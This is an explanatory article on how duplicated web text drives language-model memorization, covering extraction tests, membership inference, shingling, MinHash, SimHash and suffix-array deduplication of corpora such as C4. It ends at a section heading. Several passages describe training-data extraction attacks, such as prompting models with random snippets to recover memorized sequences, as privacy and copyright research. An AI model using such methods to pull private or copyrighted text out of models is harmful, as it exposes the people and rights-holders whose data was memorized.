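# How duplicated web text shapes what AI models memorize and reproduce

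## What it means for a model to memorize text, and why the web holds so many copies

In research on language models, memorization means that a model has stored a specific piece of training data and can reproduce it exactly or nearly so. A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text that comes mostly from the web. Much of the web is duplicated. The same news story can appear on dozens of sites, and the same software licence appears at the top of countless files. A passage with many copies takes up more of the training than a passage that occurs once. Whether models then repeat that passage matters for privacy, copyright and how developers should clean their data.

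### How training raises the probability of a passage

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. During training, the software computes the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows in the corpus. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, and a probability of 0.001 gives a loss of 6.9. The software then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss on the current batch of text.

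Lowering a model's loss on a passage means raising the probability it assigns to the passage's exact tokens. Each training step on a passage therefore makes the model slightly more likely to reproduce it, and a step on a second copy moves the model further in much the same direction.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens, and a perplexity of 1 means it is certain. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a model is likely to reproduce a long passage verbatim only if it is nearly certain of almost every token. A 50-token passage with perplexity P has probability P⁻⁵⁰, which is 10⁻⁵⁰ (effectively zero) at a perplexity of 10, a little under 1 in 100 at 1.1, and about 61% at 1.01.

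*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) measured how the effects of repeated copies add up. The researchers took partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model whose training data are public, and resumed training with invented passages mixed in, including one about a government of Mars. They inserted some passages once and others ten times, at intervals of 100 training steps. After each step they measured the log probability of short phrases from the passages. It jumped soon after the model trained on a passage, then fell part of the way back as the model trained on other text. The gains still accumulated with repetition, but the first encounter produced the largest jump, so ten copies have less than ten times the effect of one. Because the model partly forgets a passage between copies, their timing matters as well as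 their number.

### The standard test of extraction

Researchers test whether a model has memorized a passage by looking for it in the model's output, because they can't read it directly from the parameters. They split a passage from the training corpus into a prefix and a suffix, prompt the model with the prefix, and check whether the continuation matches the suffix token for token. They usually generate the continuation with greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step and so always gives the same output for the same prompt. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, call a suffix that passes this test extractable. Their suffixes were 50 tokens long, about 25 words on average, and 50 tokens has become the usual length.

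Suppose a corpus contains this notice: "The Harbour Road ferry leaves at six each morning except on Sundays, when the first boat is at nine." A researcher prompts the model with the first nine words, up to "morning". If greedy decoding returns the other ten exactly, the notice counts as memorized under an exact-match test. If the output ends "when the first boat leaves at nine", the notice doesn't count as memorized, because one word is different.

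Ten words would be too few to test for memorization, because a capable model can guess a short ending that it has never stored. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often this happens. They prompted OLMo 2 32B with 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after that data ended. With ten-token suffixes, the model completed 7.54% of the passages from its training data. The false-positive rate, based on the later entries, was 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization was ordinary predictability. With 50-token suffixes, the two figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, so the longer test found much less memorization, but nearly all of it was real.

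In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) reached the same length, 50 tokens, by a different method. They looked for overlaps between news articles published after the large training corpora were collected. Apart from direct quotations, they found no shared run longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe.

Longer prompts can also extract more memorized text. In a sample that Carlini and colleagues weighted towards repeated text, lengthening the prompt from 50 to 450 tokens raised the extractable share from 33% to 65% for the same model. A model may therefore have memorized a passage even if one prompt fails to extract it.

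### What other tests find, and what they miss

Greedy decoding can miss a passage that the model is quite likely to produce. In the ferry example, suppose each word is one token and the model gives nine of the ten suffix words a probability of 0.99. After "boat", however, it gives "leaves" 0.55 and the correct word, "is", only 0.40. Greedy decoding will choose "leaves" every time. Most chatbots instead pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, which would produce the exact notice with probability 0.40 × 0.99⁹, or about 37%.

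Probabilistic extraction measures the probability that a model will produce a given text. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the open model Pythia 12B. The model's top choice was correct for the first 36 tokens of a 50-token suffix. The correct next token ranked second, so greedy decoding chose a wrong token and never returned to the original text. Random sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step produced the full suffix with probability 16.2%, so a user would need about six tries on average. In general, n independent tries produce a suffix of probability p at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A single pass of the model over the known text yields p, so no one has to run the tries. The method requires the text in advance, and in its basic form it counts only exact matches.

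Near-verbatim matching relaxes that last condition. It accepts any continuation within a small edit distance of the suffix, measured in tokens replaced, added or removed. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) give the example of a sentence from *The Great Gatsby* and the model Llama 1 13B. The model's probability of producing the exact text was 0.143, and its probabilities of producing two close variants were 0.148 and 0.067, so the chance of a recognisable copy was at least 0.36. Across their Wikipedia sample, OLMo 2 32B passed the exact probabilistic test on 1.42% of sequences and the near-verbatim one on 2.57%. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token suffix has over a trillion variants within two replacements, so the researchers could compute only a lower bound from the most likely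 ones. Choosing the edit distance also requires a judgement about how much a text can differ from the original and still count as a copy.

All of these tests start from a known training passage, which an outsider usually doesn't have. Nasr and colleagues instead prompted open models with random five-token snippets of Wikipedia, generated a billion tokens from each model, and searched the training data for matching runs of 50 tokens. This method is called unprompted generation because the prompt is not the true prefix of a training passage, and it comes closer to showing what an outsider could obtain. It recovered hundreds of thousands of distinct sequences or more per model, while an earlier attack on GPT-2 had confirmed about 600. Most of the difference arose because the earlier team had checked for matches by searching the web by hand, while Nasr and colleagues could search the training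 data itself. The method misses any memorized text that the model doesn't happen to write, and matches are hard to confirm without access to the training data.

Membership inference tests only whether a given text was in the training data, typically by checking whether the model's loss on it is lower than expected. The stronger versions set that expectation by training many reference models, some with the text and some without. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 such models. They scored the attack by the chance that it ranks a random training text above a random outside text, where 0.5 is guessing. Under typical training conditions, the score stayed below 0.7. Of the 1,000 texts that the attack flagged most confidently in one model, 713 had been in the training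 data. Although the model's loss was enough to identify these texts, the researchers could not extract any of them in any practical sense, since even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 tries.

### Stored text and produced text

*The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), an essay for lawyers, distinguishes three terms that people often use interchangeably. Memorization is a property of the model. A model has memorized a specific piece of training data if someone could reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it from the model, by any means. Regurgitation is the model's output of such a copy, whether or not the user sought it. Extraction is regurgitation that the user sought, usually by supplying the text that precedes the passage in the training data.

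They argue that copying begins in training, when the model memorizes text, rather than with the prompt. Regurgitation is a symptom of that memorization. A filter that blocks copied output therefore changes what users receive but leaves the model as it was, while removing duplicates before training is meant to change the model itself.

An extraction rate is best read as a lower bound on memorization, because a model can memorize text that users are unlikely to extract. Cooper and colleagues, in the work that compared older and newer Wikipedia entries, also measured the probability that Llama 3.1 70B gave to overlapping 50-token stretches of *The Da Vinci Code*. As a baseline, they used a later book by the same author, which the model had not trained on. Stretches covering 68.5% of the older novel had a higher probability than anything in the later book's own prose, and the researchers count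 these as memorized. A user could expect to extract only 12.3% of the novel verbatim within 100,000 tries. The 68.5% figure depends on the later book being a fair match, and it includes some stretches so improbable that no one will ever see them in an output.

### Where the copies come from

News is the best-documented source of duplicated text. Agencies such as the Associated Press have long distributed stories to member papers, and syndicates have distributed columns. Local editors then cut the text to fit, as *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (2022) describes, so one story survives in many lengths. The practice carried over to the web. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) found that 17% to 20% of the articles in its news sample belonged to chains of near-copies, depending on the similarity threshold. Of 150 matched pairs labelled with AI help, 52 were agency stories, 40 came from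 outlets with the same owner and 22 were other syndicated material. Another 27 were false matches, mostly different stories that shared a login notice, paywall text or report template.

Websites repeat their menus, cookie notices and legal disclaimers on every page, and *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found that the most frequent duplicates in OSCAR, a large web corpus, were all such boilerplate. Programs also produce near-copies by filling in templates. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) found that much of the near-duplicate text in two corpora was computer-generated and identical except for names of places, businesses, products or dates. Programmers paste the same licence into many files, and *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found licences among the passages that a small OLMo model could complete word for word.

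Other copies are deliberate. A mirror is a site or page that republishes another's content, often to keep software manuals or public-domain books available when one server fails. Writers also quote famous passages in new works, as the recent novel *Sunrise on the Reaping* does repeatedly with Poe's "The Raven". Some copies exist only in the corpus, because crawlers, the programs that download the web, return to the same address month after month, and a corpus that combines several crawls contains the page once for each visit.

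*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that removing identical copies eliminated 66% of the input documents for the open model Olmo 3, leaving 12.7 billion. Looser matching and the removal of repeated boilerplate reduced that to 9.7 billion.

### Four degrees of sameness

The Olmo 3 team needed several rounds because "copy" covers more than identical text. The ferry notice can recur in four ways:

| Degree | Meaning | The ferry notice again |
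|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicate | A passage identical to another, token for token | The notice, unchanged, on a second site |
| Near-duplicate | A document that shares most of its wording with another, above a chosen similarity threshold | The whole timetable page with a new header and date |
| Fuzzy duplicate | A passage that differs by a few replaced, added or removed tokens | "…when the first boat leaves at nine" |
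| Semantic duplicate | A text that says the same in other words or another language | "Boats run from 6 a.m., or from 9 a.m. on Sundays" |

Looser degrees of duplication are harder for software to find, but they still affect the model. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that fuzzy duplicates add to the memorization of the passage they resemble. Even paraphrases have some effect. When Chang and colleagues replaced their ten identical passages with ten rewordings, the identical passages produced larger jumps, but those gains faded faster, and by the end of the run the two sets of gains were about level. That result concerns short phrases, however, and provides little evidence about whether paraphrases could teach a model 50 tokens of exact wording.

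In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can still complete a passage after its exact copies are removed from the training data. They trained models from scratch, collected the 50-token passages that each model could complete, deleted every identical occurrence from the corpus and trained again. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages. Deleting any stretch of text that shared as few as five consecutive tokens with one of these passages cut the figure to about 1%, and the remaining completions were increasingly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

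Liu and colleagues take this as a warning not to infer that a text was in the training data just because a model can complete it. Cooper and colleagues object that the deleted passages were effectively still in the data, because near-duplicates remained. The evidence favours this objection in ordinary cases, because Liu and colleagues found a close variant in the corpus for every passage they looked up that the model could still complete. A model can therefore still learn a text after every exact copy has been removed.

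Even if the number of copies of a passage on the web predicts whether a model will reproduce it, removing copies before training may not prevent the model from doing so. Deduplication software removes only the copies it detects, and it normally leaves one behind.

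## The AltaVista crawl of 1996: counting the web's copies with shingles

Search engines had to handle duplicate pages long before anyone trained a language model on the web. Extra copies took up storage, and users disliked results that listed the same manual ten times. Researchers at Digital Equipment Corporation, which owned the search engine AltaVista, made the first count of copies on the scale of the whole web. In *Syntactic Clustering of the Web*, Broder, Glassman and colleagues (1997) grouped 30 million pages that AltaVista had collected in April 1996 into clusters of similar documents. Developers still clean training data with methods derived from theirs.

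Broder and colleagues counted two pages as similar if at least half of their ten-word sequences were the same. They found 3.6 million clusters of similar pages, containing 12.3 million pages in total. So 41% of the pages in the crawl had at least one exact or near copy. A search engine that kept one page per cluster could have dropped 8.7 million pages, or 29% of the crawl. In 2.1 million of the clusters, which held 5.3 million pages, every page was identical. The other 1.5 million clusters held 7 million pages, a mixture of exact and edited copies, many of which a search for identical pages would have missed.

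### Shingles, resemblance and containment

Finding edited copies requires a measure of similarity that tolerates small changes. Broder and colleagues removed formatting and capitalization from each page, then listed every run of ten consecutive words, which they called a shingle. A page of 1,000 words has 991 overlapping shingles, but a shingle that occurs twice on a page counts once.

The resemblance of two documents, A and B, is the number of shingles they share divided by the number of distinct shingles in both together:

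r(A, B) = |S(A) ∩ S(B)| / |S(A) ∪ S(B)|

Here S(A) is the set of shingles in A. This ratio is the Jaccard similarity. It is 1 for two documents with the same shingles and 0 for two documents with none in common. Containment divides the same overlap by the shingles of A alone, so it measures how much of A appears in B:

c(A, B) = |S(A) ∩ S(B)| / |S(A)|

Two-word shingles keep this example short. The sentences "the ferry leaves at six each morning" and "the ferry leaves at nine each morning" have six shingles each and share four: "the ferry", "ferry leaves", "leaves at" and "each morning". Together they have eight distinct shingles, so their resemblance is 4/8, or 0.5. The containment of either sentence in the other is 4/6, or 0.67.

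One different word in seven halved the resemblance because that word belongs to two shingles in each sentence. With three-word shingles, the sentences share only two out of eight, and the resemblance falls to 0.25. Broder describes this trade-off in shingle length in *On the resemblance and containment of documents*. Single-word shingles ignore order, so a scrambled page would match the original perfectly, but with long shingles a small edit lowers the score a great deal.

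Containment matters for text that people quote. Suppose a guidebook page with 600 distinct shingles quotes the first ferry sentence in full. All 6 of the sentence's shingles are in the page, so its containment is 1, but the resemblance between the two is only 6/600, or 0.01. If a thousand otherwise different pages quote the same sentence, a search based on resemblance will find no duplicates among them, even though a model trained on those pages will process the sentence a thousand times.

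### Why matching minimums measure resemblance

Thirty million pages form about 450 trillion pairs, far too many to compare in full. Broder and colleagues therefore compared small samples of each page's shingles. Their software applied a hash function, which converts each shingle into a number that looks random but is the same wherever the shingle occurs. If the software keeps the shingles with the smallest numbers, identical pages always yield identical samples, whereas independent random samples would usually differ.

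In the simplest case, it keeps only the smallest number for each page. The table shows made-up values for the eight ferry shingles under two hash functions.

| Shingle | In the "six" sentence | In the "nine" sentence | First hash | Second hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the ferry | yes | yes | 52 | 17 |
| ferry leaves | yes | yes | 31 | 64 |
| leaves at | yes | yes | 78 | 45 |
| each morning | yes | yes | 43 | 71 |
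| at six | yes | no | 14 | 83 |
| six each | yes | no | 66 | 29 |
| at nine | no | yes | 25 | 38 |
| nine each | no | yes | 90 | 56 |

The first hash gives the "six" sentence a minimum value of 14 and the "nine" sentence a minimum of 25. The second hash gives both sentences a minimum of 17.

A good hash function gives each of the eight shingles the same chance of having the smallest value. If that shingle is one of the four that both sentences contain, it is the minimum for both. Otherwise, it is the minimum for only one sentence, and the other sentence has a larger minimum. The chance that the minimums match is therefore 4/8, which equals the resemblance. The same argument holds for any two documents, because each shingle in their union is equally likely to have the smallest value, and the minimums match only when that shingle is in the intersection.

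Comparing two documents with a single hash function shows only whether their minimums match. MinHash repeats the comparison with n hash functions and estimates resemblance as the share of minimums that match. For a true resemblance r, the standard error is √(r(1 − r)/n), or 0.05 when r is 0.5 and n is 100. Broder considered 100 samples reasonable and 200 more than enough. With that many samples, a pair with a true resemblance below 50% has less than a 0.1% chance of being estimated above 90%.

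For the AltaVista crawl, the team used a variant that Broder also proved correct. They kept every hash value divisible by 25, which came to about 600 million values, or 20 per page. With samples that small, the standard error near the 50% threshold is about 0.1, so individual matches near the threshold were rough. Unlike a fixed number of minimums, this sample grows with the page, so the variant can estimate containment as well as resemblance. But a very short page may have no sample.

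### From shared shingles to clusters

The software then sorted the sampled values, keeping each with the page it came from, so pages that shared a shingle ended up next to each other. It counted the shared shingles for each such pair and linked the pairs that passed the threshold. The whole job took about 10.5 days of processor time.

Very common shingles would have made the comparison much slower, since a shingle on 1,000 pages produces almost 500,000 pairs of pages. The team therefore ignored any shingle that occurred in more than 1,000 documents. Broder and colleagues report that nearly all of these were generated by programs and included shared headers and footers, tags that named the software behind a page, and sequences of numbers. Ignoring them made sense for a search engine, because two unrelated pages can have the same footer. But the comparison also left out the most repeated passages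 on the web, which a language model would train on most often.

The clusters don't give a duplicate count for any particular passage either. If page A resembles page B and B resembles page C, all three end up in one cluster, even if A and C have little in common. Successive drafts of a paper can form a chain in which the first and the last are quite different. A cluster of 100 pages may therefore contain a given paragraph 100 times, or only a few.

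### Matching in bands

Later systems avoided counting shared shingles pair by pair. They divided each page's minimums into bands and compared two pages only if all the minimums in at least one band matched. Computer scientists call this locality-sensitive hashing, because similar items are likely to get the same hash value.

Suppose two documents have Jaccard similarity s, and each of r bands holds b minimums. (From here on, r is the number of bands.) A single minimum agrees with probability s, so a whole band agrees with probability sᵇ. The chance that a band fails to match is 1 − sᵇ, and the chance that all r bands fail is (1 − sᵇ)ʳ. The pair becomes a candidate match with probability

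1 − (1 − sᵇ)ʳ

*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* applied 9,000 hash functions, in 450 bands of 20, to five-word shingles from C4, a large corpus of web text.

| Jaccard similarity | Chance that one band matches | Chance that at least one of 450 bands matches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.004% | 1.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.08% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| 0.9 | 12% | almost 100% |

The chance of a match rises steeply with s because s is raised to the 20th power. Wider bands make a match less likely, so the steep rise occurs at higher similarities. Adding more bands moves it to lower similarities.

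Banding only proposes candidate pairs, so the researchers then computed each pair's actual Jaccard similarity and kept the pairs above 0.8. They also required an edit similarity above 0.8, which measures the share of tokens left unchanged when one document is edited into the other. A pair with a Jaccard similarity of 0.79 has a 98% chance of becoming a candidate, but it then fails the Jaccard check, and both documents stay in the corpus.

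Two pages with a similarity of about 0.79 can still have nearly all their words in common. A page of 450 words has 446 five-word shingles. If someone changes ten words, spread evenly through the page, each change replaces five shingles. The two versions then share 396 of 496 distinct shingles, a similarity of 0.798, although almost 98% of their words are the same. The unchanged stretches average 40 words, or roughly 50 tokens, which is about the usual length for memorization tests.

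Both versions would survive a cut-off of 0.8 unless a third version, close enough to each, linked them. A much-edited text could keep many such variants, each too different from the others to count as a copy, and a model would train on the unchanged stretches in every one. Ten changed words in a single block would affect only 14 shingles and leave the similarity at 0.94, so the method tolerates one replaced paragraph much better than light edits throughout. (Suffix arrays, which search for repeated passages inside documents, can find the unchanged stretches in either case.)

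The settings can greatly change a count. Fetterly, Manasse and Najork (2004), in *On the Evolution of Clusters of Near-Duplicate Web Pages*, also used five-word shingles, but they kept 84 minimums in six bands of 14 and required two bands to match. A pair with similarity 0.95 had almost a 90% chance of passing, and a pair with similarity 0.8 had a 2.6% chance. Under the C4 settings, that second pair would have a 99.5% chance of being proposed as a match. Fetterly and colleagues wanted only very close copies, and their stricter test was also fast, clustering 150 million pages in about three hours.

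Broder and colleagues had already tried a faster method that combined several shingles into a "super shingle", but found that it could not detect containment. When a long page includes a short one, its extra shingles are scattered among the shared ones in sorted order and break up the groups. The method also worked poorly on short pages, which have too few shingles to form many groups.

### SimHash and long documents

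In 2002 the computer scientist Moses Charikar proposed another way to summarise a document, now known as SimHash. Henzinger (2006), in *Finding Near-Duplicate Web Pages*, describes a version that summarises each page in 384 bits. Each word has a fixed list of 384 random values, each +1 or −1. The software adds the lists for all the words on a page, position by position, and records a 1 where the total is positive and a 0 elsewhere. Two pages with nearly the same words have nearly the same totals, so few of their bits differ.

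The share of bits that differ is approximately θ/π, where θ is the angle between the two pages' word-count vectors. Henzinger set the threshold at 372 agreeing bits, which allows up to 12 to differ and corresponds to an angle of about 6 degrees. Unlike shingling, this version of SimHash accounts for how often each word occurs but ignores word order.

SimHash did poorly on long documents in the ROOTS corpus, the 1.6-terabyte collection behind the multilingual language model BLOOM. In *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus*, Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues (2023) applied it to web text already stripped of exact duplicates, using runs of six words instead of single words and allowing four bits to differ. The method marked about 0.7% of documents as near-duplicates, but the team found false matches among the long ones. They attributed these to the fact that SimHash ignores the order of the runs, which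 makes long documents more likely to look alike. The summary also has a fixed size, so adding a paragraph to a long document may change few of its bits.

The team did not use SimHash to discard documents longer than 6,000 characters. Instead, they used a suffix array to search those documents for long shared passages, and found that 21.67% of the data, measured in bytes, was duplicated. This figure counts passages while the earlier percentage counts whole documents, but the gap between them suggests how much repetition a comparison of whole documents can miss. For computer code, Laurençon and colleagues used MinHash with bands and found that almost 32% of the data was near-duplicates.

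SimHash is still used on smaller units of text. The pipeline in *Institutional Books* (2026), which cleans scanned books, compares pages within a volume and treats two as near-duplicates if their 128-bit hashes differ in at most 6 bits. Early tests showed another weakness of SimHash, which is that repetitive text could dominate a page's hash so that it reflected little else on the page.

### Shingling and SimHash on 1.6 billion pages

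Henzinger, then at Google, ran shingling and SimHash on 1.6 billion pages from the company's crawler. Shingling used eight-word shingles and the same six bands of 14 as Fetterly and colleagues, and each method stored 48 bytes per page. Henzinger set the SimHash threshold so that both methods would find roughly the same number of correct pairs, and had a human judge label about 1,900 matches from each. Nobody could check every pair in a collection that large, so the number of copies that both methods missed is unknown.

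| Share of matches judged correct | Shingling | SimHash |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Both pages on the same site | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Pages on different sites | 0.86 | 0.90 |

Both methods worked well on pages from different sites but badly on pages from the same site, which often have the same menus and notices around different content. SimHash scored higher overall mainly because 26% of its matches were between pages from different sites, compared with 8% for shingling.

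Shingling wrongly matched pages with long stretches of boilerplate and one block of distinct text. Entries in one genetics database made up 19% of its matches, and the judge rejected every one that came up for review. SimHash wrongly matched pages from a British business directory that shared about 1,000 words and differed in one to five scattered ones, such as a phone number. Shingling avoided those errors because each scattered change alters several shingles.

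Only about 4% of a sample of shingling's matches passed the SimHash threshold, and about 4% of SimHash's matches passed the shingling test, so a count of near-duplicates depends heavily on the method used. Henzinger combined the two methods by keeping a shingling match only if at least 355 of the 384 SimHash bits agreed. That raised the share of correct matches to 79% and retained 79% of the correct pairs that shingling had found.

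Henzinger's standard of correctness suits a search engine. She counted two shop pages with the same boilerplate but different products as a false match, since a user would want to see both. A developer worried about memorization might well disagree, because the boilerplate would appear twice in a model's training data. For that developer, some of the "incorrect" matches within a site are real duplicates of a passage, and the error is in treating the whole page as redundant.

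### Mirrors, and how long copies last

In 1999 Krishna Bharat and Andrei Broder looked for whole sites that were copies of each other. According to Fetterly and colleagues, they searched 180 million web addresses for pairs of hosts whose addresses had the same endings, such as folder and file names, and found about 30,000 candidate pairs. They then downloaded around 20 pages from each pair and compared them. Almost 17,000 pairs turned out to be mirrors, so matching file names alone did not reliably identify copied text.

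Mirrors also showed up in the count by Fetterly and colleagues, who downloaded the same 150 million pages once a week for 11 weeks from November 2002. Large clusters were generally much rarer than small ones, but clusters of around 100 pages were sometimes five to ten times as common as that pattern predicted. Mirroring was the cause in every case the researchers examined. For example, about 100 servers carried copies of Tucows, a directory of free software, which created many clusters of about 100 pages.

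Large clusters didn't always mean that many people had copied something. The biggest contained 921,374 pornographic pages under 6,286 host names that all led to three machines. Another held 201,869 storefronts for a health-food company, identical except for the franchisee's name. A third consisted of 92,629 pages containing only the title "Untitled document", spread over more than 31,000 machines.

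In the first week of Fetterly and colleagues' data, 38% of the pages had a near-duplicate, and 29.2% were surplus if one page per cluster was kept as the original. The AltaVista figures were similar, at 41% and 29%. The close agreement is partly luck, because the AltaVista team counted pages as near-duplicates at 50% resemblance, while Fetterly and colleagues looked for pairs at around 95%. Under the strictest test Fetterly and colleagues used, which required a similarity above 99%, 22.2% of the pages were surplus.

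The clusters were stable. Apart from the few clusters of more than 100,000 pages, an average of 78% to 95% of the pages that were together in the first week stayed together, depending on cluster size. Most pages that left did so because they went offline. The researchers followed a fixed list of addresses, so they could not see new copies appear, and the clusters may have grown.

This stability meant that a search engine could revisit one page per cluster and skip the rest, but it also multiplies the copies in a training corpus built from several crawls. If 100 servers mirror a page and a developer combines four monthly crawls without deduplication, the corpus may contain the page 400 times.

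### From copies on the web to copies in training

Any such count describes the pages one crawler collected. Henzinger notes that the share of duplicates depends especially on how a crawler handles session identifiers, codes that some sites add to a page's address for each visit. A crawler that treats every code as a new address downloads the same page repeatedly. In Henzinger's data, an earlier step had removed 25% to 30% of the pages as exact duplicates, and the two methods found near-duplicates for only about 2% of the rest.

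The same problem affects recent figures from Common Crawl, the non-profit whose monthly crawls supplied the text for C4 and the web portion of ROOTS. Common Crawl publishes the number of pages it captures each month, along with estimates of the number of distinct addresses and distinct contents. Both estimates are lower than the page count because of duplicates. Two pages count as having the same content only if their raw files are identical, so a copy that differs only in its date counts as distinct.

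Duplicate counts also reflect the crawler's schedule. In the mailing-list thread *Pages versus URLs, and uniqueness of WAT file entries*, a member of the Common Crawl team explained that the crawler marks pages with identical files as duplicates and revisits them less often. The member said this policy had reduced exact duplicates to an acceptable level, but had not counted near-duplicates. A low number of exact copies in a monthly crawl is therefore weak evidence that the web itself has few. Each crawl also fetches only some of the pages Common Crawl knows about. Common Crawl's chart for its own website shows that one crawl fetched far fewer pages than were in its database of pages already fetched.

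Developers then filter the pages the crawler collects. For ROOTS, Laurençon and colleagues removed web documents with too much repetition, too few words or too many terms typical of pornographic spam, among other faults. The filters discarded 17.2% of the English documents, 5.2% of the Basque and 48.8% of the Bengali. Such filters probably remove copied pages more often than other pages, since spam and near-empty pages made up some of the largest clusters in the 2002 crawl. For some other websites, the team also deleted any line that appeared on more than 1% of a site's pages, which removes repeated menus but keeps the pages.

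In the last step, training, a model may go through the same corpus more than once. The models in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* each made two passes, so even a passage with a single copy came up twice. Suppose the ferry notice appears on 100 websites. A crawler might fetch 60 of those pages, a quality filter might keep 40, and deduplication might reduce those to five versions too different to match. After two passes, the model would have trained on the notice ten times, which nobody could have worked out from the original 100.

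## The C4 corpus: models trained with and without duplicates

*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, published in July 2021 by Katherine Lee, Daphne Ippolito and colleagues at Google and the University of Pennsylvania, made the first direct comparison of models trained on the same corpus with and without its duplicates. This kind of comparison can show how duplicates affect a model, which a count of them can't. The largest models had 1.5 billion parameters, which is small today, and deduplication has since become a routine step in preparing training data. The results still matter, partly because two other teams tested the same models. The three teams estimated that deduplication reduces copying by factors of about 10, 20 and 3.

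### What C4 still contained after cleaning

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is English web text filtered from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. Dodge, Sap and colleagues put its size at 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021). C4's makers had already tried to remove duplicates by keeping only one copy of any three-sentence span that occurred more than once, according to *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019).

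Many copies survived that filter. Lee and colleagues found a 61-word passage of clumsy advice on wedding decoration that occurred word for word 61,036 times. The passage is the end of one sentence and the whole of the next, so any three-sentence span containing it also includes other text, which can differ from page to page. This is probably why the filter didn't remove it.

The team measured duplication in C4 and three other corpora. They used MinHash to find near-duplicate documents and searched separately for passages of at least 50 tokens that occurred more than once.

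| Corpus | Contents | Near-duplicate documents | Tokens in repeated passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | General web pages | 3.04% | 7.18% |
| RealNews | Articles from news sites | 13.63% | 19.4% |
| LM1B | Single sentences from news | 4.86% | 0.76% |
| Wiki-40B | English Wikipedia | 0.39% | 2.76% |

LM1B has few repeated passages only because 90% of its entries are shorter than 50 tokens. In C4, 1.8 million of the near-duplicate clusters were pairs, but 280 clusters had more than 5,000 documents each, and the largest had 250,933. One website contributed 4,883 pages, all near-duplicates.

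RealNews has far more duplication than C4, mainly because news sites republish each other's articles. The makers of RealNews had removed any article whose first 100 characters matched those of another, but this missed copies with a changed opening. Lee and colleagues give the example of a Reuters story about motorcycles in Southeast Asia, which also appears in the corpus with a photo caption in front of it. Sites that collect other outlets' stories had some of the highest rates of duplication. On one, 92% of 73,403 articles were near-duplicates.

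### Finding repeated passages with a suffix array

MinHash misses passages shared by otherwise different pages. To find these, Lee and colleagues used a suffix array, which Udi Manber and Gene Myers had described in 1993. It lists every position in a text, sorted by the suffix that starts there. Here, a suffix is all the text from a given position to the end, rather than the 50-token continuation in an extraction test.

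The word "banana" has six suffixes, one for each starting position. In alphabetical order, they are:

| Suffix | Starting position | Opening letters shared with the suffix above |
|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | – |
| ana | 4 | 1 |
| anana | 2 | 3 |
| banana | 1 | 0 |
| na | 5 | 0 |
| nana | 3 | 2 |

The suffix array is the middle column: 6, 4, 2, 1, 5, 3. Sorting puts suffixes with the same opening next to each other, so the software can find repeats by comparing neighbours instead of every possible pair of positions. If it looks for repeats of at least three letters, it finds "ana", which begins at positions 2 and 4. (The two copies overlap in the middle "a".)

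The software joins all the documents in a corpus into one long sequence and sorts its suffixes into a list. The 61,036 copies of the wedding passage then take up 61,036 consecutive places in the list, and a single scan finds them. The software can also look up a passage by checking the middle of the list, discarding the half that can't contain the passage, and repeating. For a corpus the size of C4, that takes about 40 steps. The list for C4 took up 1.5 terabytes, and a machine with 96 processor cores built it in under 12 hours.

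When two documents shared a passage of 50 tokens or more, the software deleted it from one of them. A low threshold would have removed ordinary phrases, since matches of fewer than ten tokens are common. The researchers inspected 25-token matches by hand, found no accidental ones, and doubled the length to be safe. Deleting the shared passages reduced C4 from 177.3 billion tokens to 165.4 billion, as counted with the team's own tokenizer. Removing near-duplicate documents instead left 173.7 billion.

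The team built a single array for the whole of C4, which is too costly for most corpora today. Developers usually divide a corpus into parts, called shards, and run the search on each one separately, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*. The software never compares copies in different shards. Wang and colleagues model a rule under which a copy survives only if no other copy falls in its shard. If a passage has C copies, spread at random over N shards, the expected share that survives is

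(1 − 1/N)ᶜ⁻¹

because each of the other C − 1 copies has a chance of 1 − 1/N of falling in a different shard. *Olmo 3* reports 56 shards for its suffix-array step. With that number, about 85% of the copies of a ten-copy passage would survive, 17% for a passage with 100 copies, and practically none for a passage with 1,000. Real pipelines use other rules as well, so these are only rough figures. Still, a recent corpus described as deduplicated may contain more exact repeats of moderately common passages than the cleaned C4 did.

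### What the three models copied

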